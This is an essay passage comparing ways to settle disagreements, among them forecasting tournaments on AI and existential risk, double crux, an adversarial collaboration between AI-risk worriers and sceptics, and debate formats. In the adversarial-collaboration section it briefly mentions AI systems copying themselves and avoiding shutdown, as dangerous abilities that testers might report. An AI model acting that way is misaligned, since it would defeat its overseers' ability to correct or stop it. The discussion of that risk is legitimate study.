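Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for many decades, so the organisers also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. The bonuses give people a reason to understand opposing views, but they reward accuracy only if the other participants are right.

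Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Avital Morris and the institute write that they had expected the forecasts to converge. On the most divisive questions, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

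Holding firm isn't necessarily irrational, though. A person who had heard all the main arguments before the tournament would have no reason to change their mind on hearing them again. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement also blamed the format. They had to argue in written comment threads with teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames, and one remembered waiting more than a week for feedback. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one wondered whether strong team identities had made both groups stubborn. Calls between a few people might have worked better, so the tournament is stronger evidence against long comment threads than against argument in general.

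By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and that both had done far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

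Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred, and the last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
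| AI score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is roughly a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI. The product of the four ratios is about 65, but that overstates the evidence because the four results are far from independent. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50.

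Short-term accuracy also had almost no connection with people's views on long-term risk. The most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried about 2100 than the rest. We therefore can't yet use people's short-term forecasting records to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe.

The most useful result may be that the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. This method requires people who disagree, but they don't have to persuade each other.

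### Looking for the fact that would change both minds

Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether their town should build a bypass. After talking, they discover that both would support it if most cars in the town centre were only passing through, and both would oppose it if most were stopping there. They can now count how many cars stop and how many pass through instead of arguing about the bypass.

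A question like this, whose answer would change both people's minds, is called a double crux. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed a technique for finding one. Each person looks for things that would change her mind, and the two compare what they find until they reach one they share. Duncan Sabien's essay *Double Crux* argues that finding it is progress even before anyone knows the answer, because both people now agree on what the original question depends on.

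There is very little evidence about how well double crux works. CFAR wrote in 2016 that the core concept was fairly settled but the way to carry it out was still changing, and Sabien labels its status "Preliminary/tentative" in the handbook version of *Double Crux*. Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment comparing the technique with ordinary conversation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the nearest thing to a test, a follow-up to the forecasting tournament. In spring 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. Their task was to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

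The median estimate among the worried participants fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small change may have had little to do with the arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk.

One of the best questions they found was whether a group that tests AI systems would report dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

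That sounds feeble, but there is a mathematical reason to expect small changes. The institute gives the example of someone who thinks the risk is 25% and has found an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, he will lower his estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't, he will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates average 25%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A worried person's possible later estimates must average out to his current one, because if he expected a lower average, he should already have lowered his estimate. So even if the answer to a question could remove three-quarters of his worry, the most likely result is that he becomes slightly more worried and moves further from the sceptics.

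Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't seem to be the problem. Many participants had found a crux of their own but not a shared one, and the questions that mattered most to one group usually mattered less to the other. The worried participants cared most about research on controlling AI, while the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

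The participants did learn that much of their disagreement was about how soon things would happen, which a debate might easily have missed. When asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a median estimate of 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. Only 22 people took part, and the project's funder had recommended some of them, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

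People can find the crux of a disagreement and still be stuck. Wilf and Miller both knew how much of their debate depended on the early market cases, but they disagreed mostly about how to interpret those cases, which they couldn't settle by looking something up.

### Debating how to find out

In *Speculations on improving debating*, former debater Richard Ngo complains that after a debate almost nobody does the research that would answer the question, or even checks the facts. He suggests a format in which teams debate how to find out what is true. Each team would design a study, then defend it while its opponents looked for flaws.

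One study he holds up as a model measures how much passengers will pay for an Uber ride. When demand was high, Uber calculated a price multiplier and then rounded it, so 2.24 became 2 times the normal fare and 2.25 became 2.5 times. Demand is practically the same in both cases, so if fewer people book at the higher price, the price is very probably the reason. A team that thought of this comparison would have contributed more than one that gave a good speech about greedy companies. Critics of the study objected to a larger conclusion the researchers drew about Uber's benefit to consumers, and an opposing team could raise that kind of objection.

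Ngo would also like teams to bet on future events and receive points later if they were right. He calls all of this daydreaming, and there are no results to report.

The format would give debaters a reason to learn about experiments, which seems a clear improvement. But the judges would still reward persuasiveness, eloquence, creativity and boldness, so a bold experiment with a hidden flaw might beat a dull one that worked. Organisers could check this fairly easily by setting questions that large trials had already answered, without telling the teams or judges. They could then see whether the winning designs would have been more likely than the losing ones to find the right answer.

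### What each method rewards

Free discussion, unlike debate, has no official penalty for admitting a weakness, but a person who does so may still lose face or friends. An adversarial collaboration gives scientists credit for a fair test whatever the result, although their reputations may still depend on their theories. Double crux offers no reward, and each person must tell an opponent exactly how to defeat her, so it probably works only between people who trust each other. Of the methods people have tried, scored forecasting rewards accuracy most directly, but only when the answer arrives soon enough for the score to matter.

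The right way to handle a disagreement therefore depends on how people could find the answer. They can solve a logical puzzle by talking it through. If a new experiment would distinguish between two theories, supporters of both should design it together. If events will settle the question within a few years, it makes sense to collect forecasts from many people and take the median.

The origin of COVID-19 is a harder case, because it is a past event and much of the evidence is missing. Wilf and Miller could still have borrowed from these methods by each writing down, before the debate, how far he would change his odds if investigators found a close relative of the virus in the Wuhan institute's records, or in animals at a farm that supplied the market. That would have made it harder for each side to say that all the newer evidence favoured it.

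Ordinary debate may still be better when people have to decide something by a fixed date and disagree about values. A council can get a forecast of how many minutes a bypass will save, but it still has to judge whether those minutes are worth the loss of a wood. Councillors need to hear the best case for each choice and then vote. Debate also suits a committee whose members all agree, since free discussion would probably just make them more confident. If two of them were asked to argue against the plan, the others would at least hear the objections. Debate can also be useful in a classroom, as its defenders argue.

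Cooperative methods also work only when both parties are willing, and in many disputes one of them has something to hide. A builder who knows about a damning inspection report has no reason to help his customer look for a double crux, but the customer's lawyer can demand the report and read it in court.
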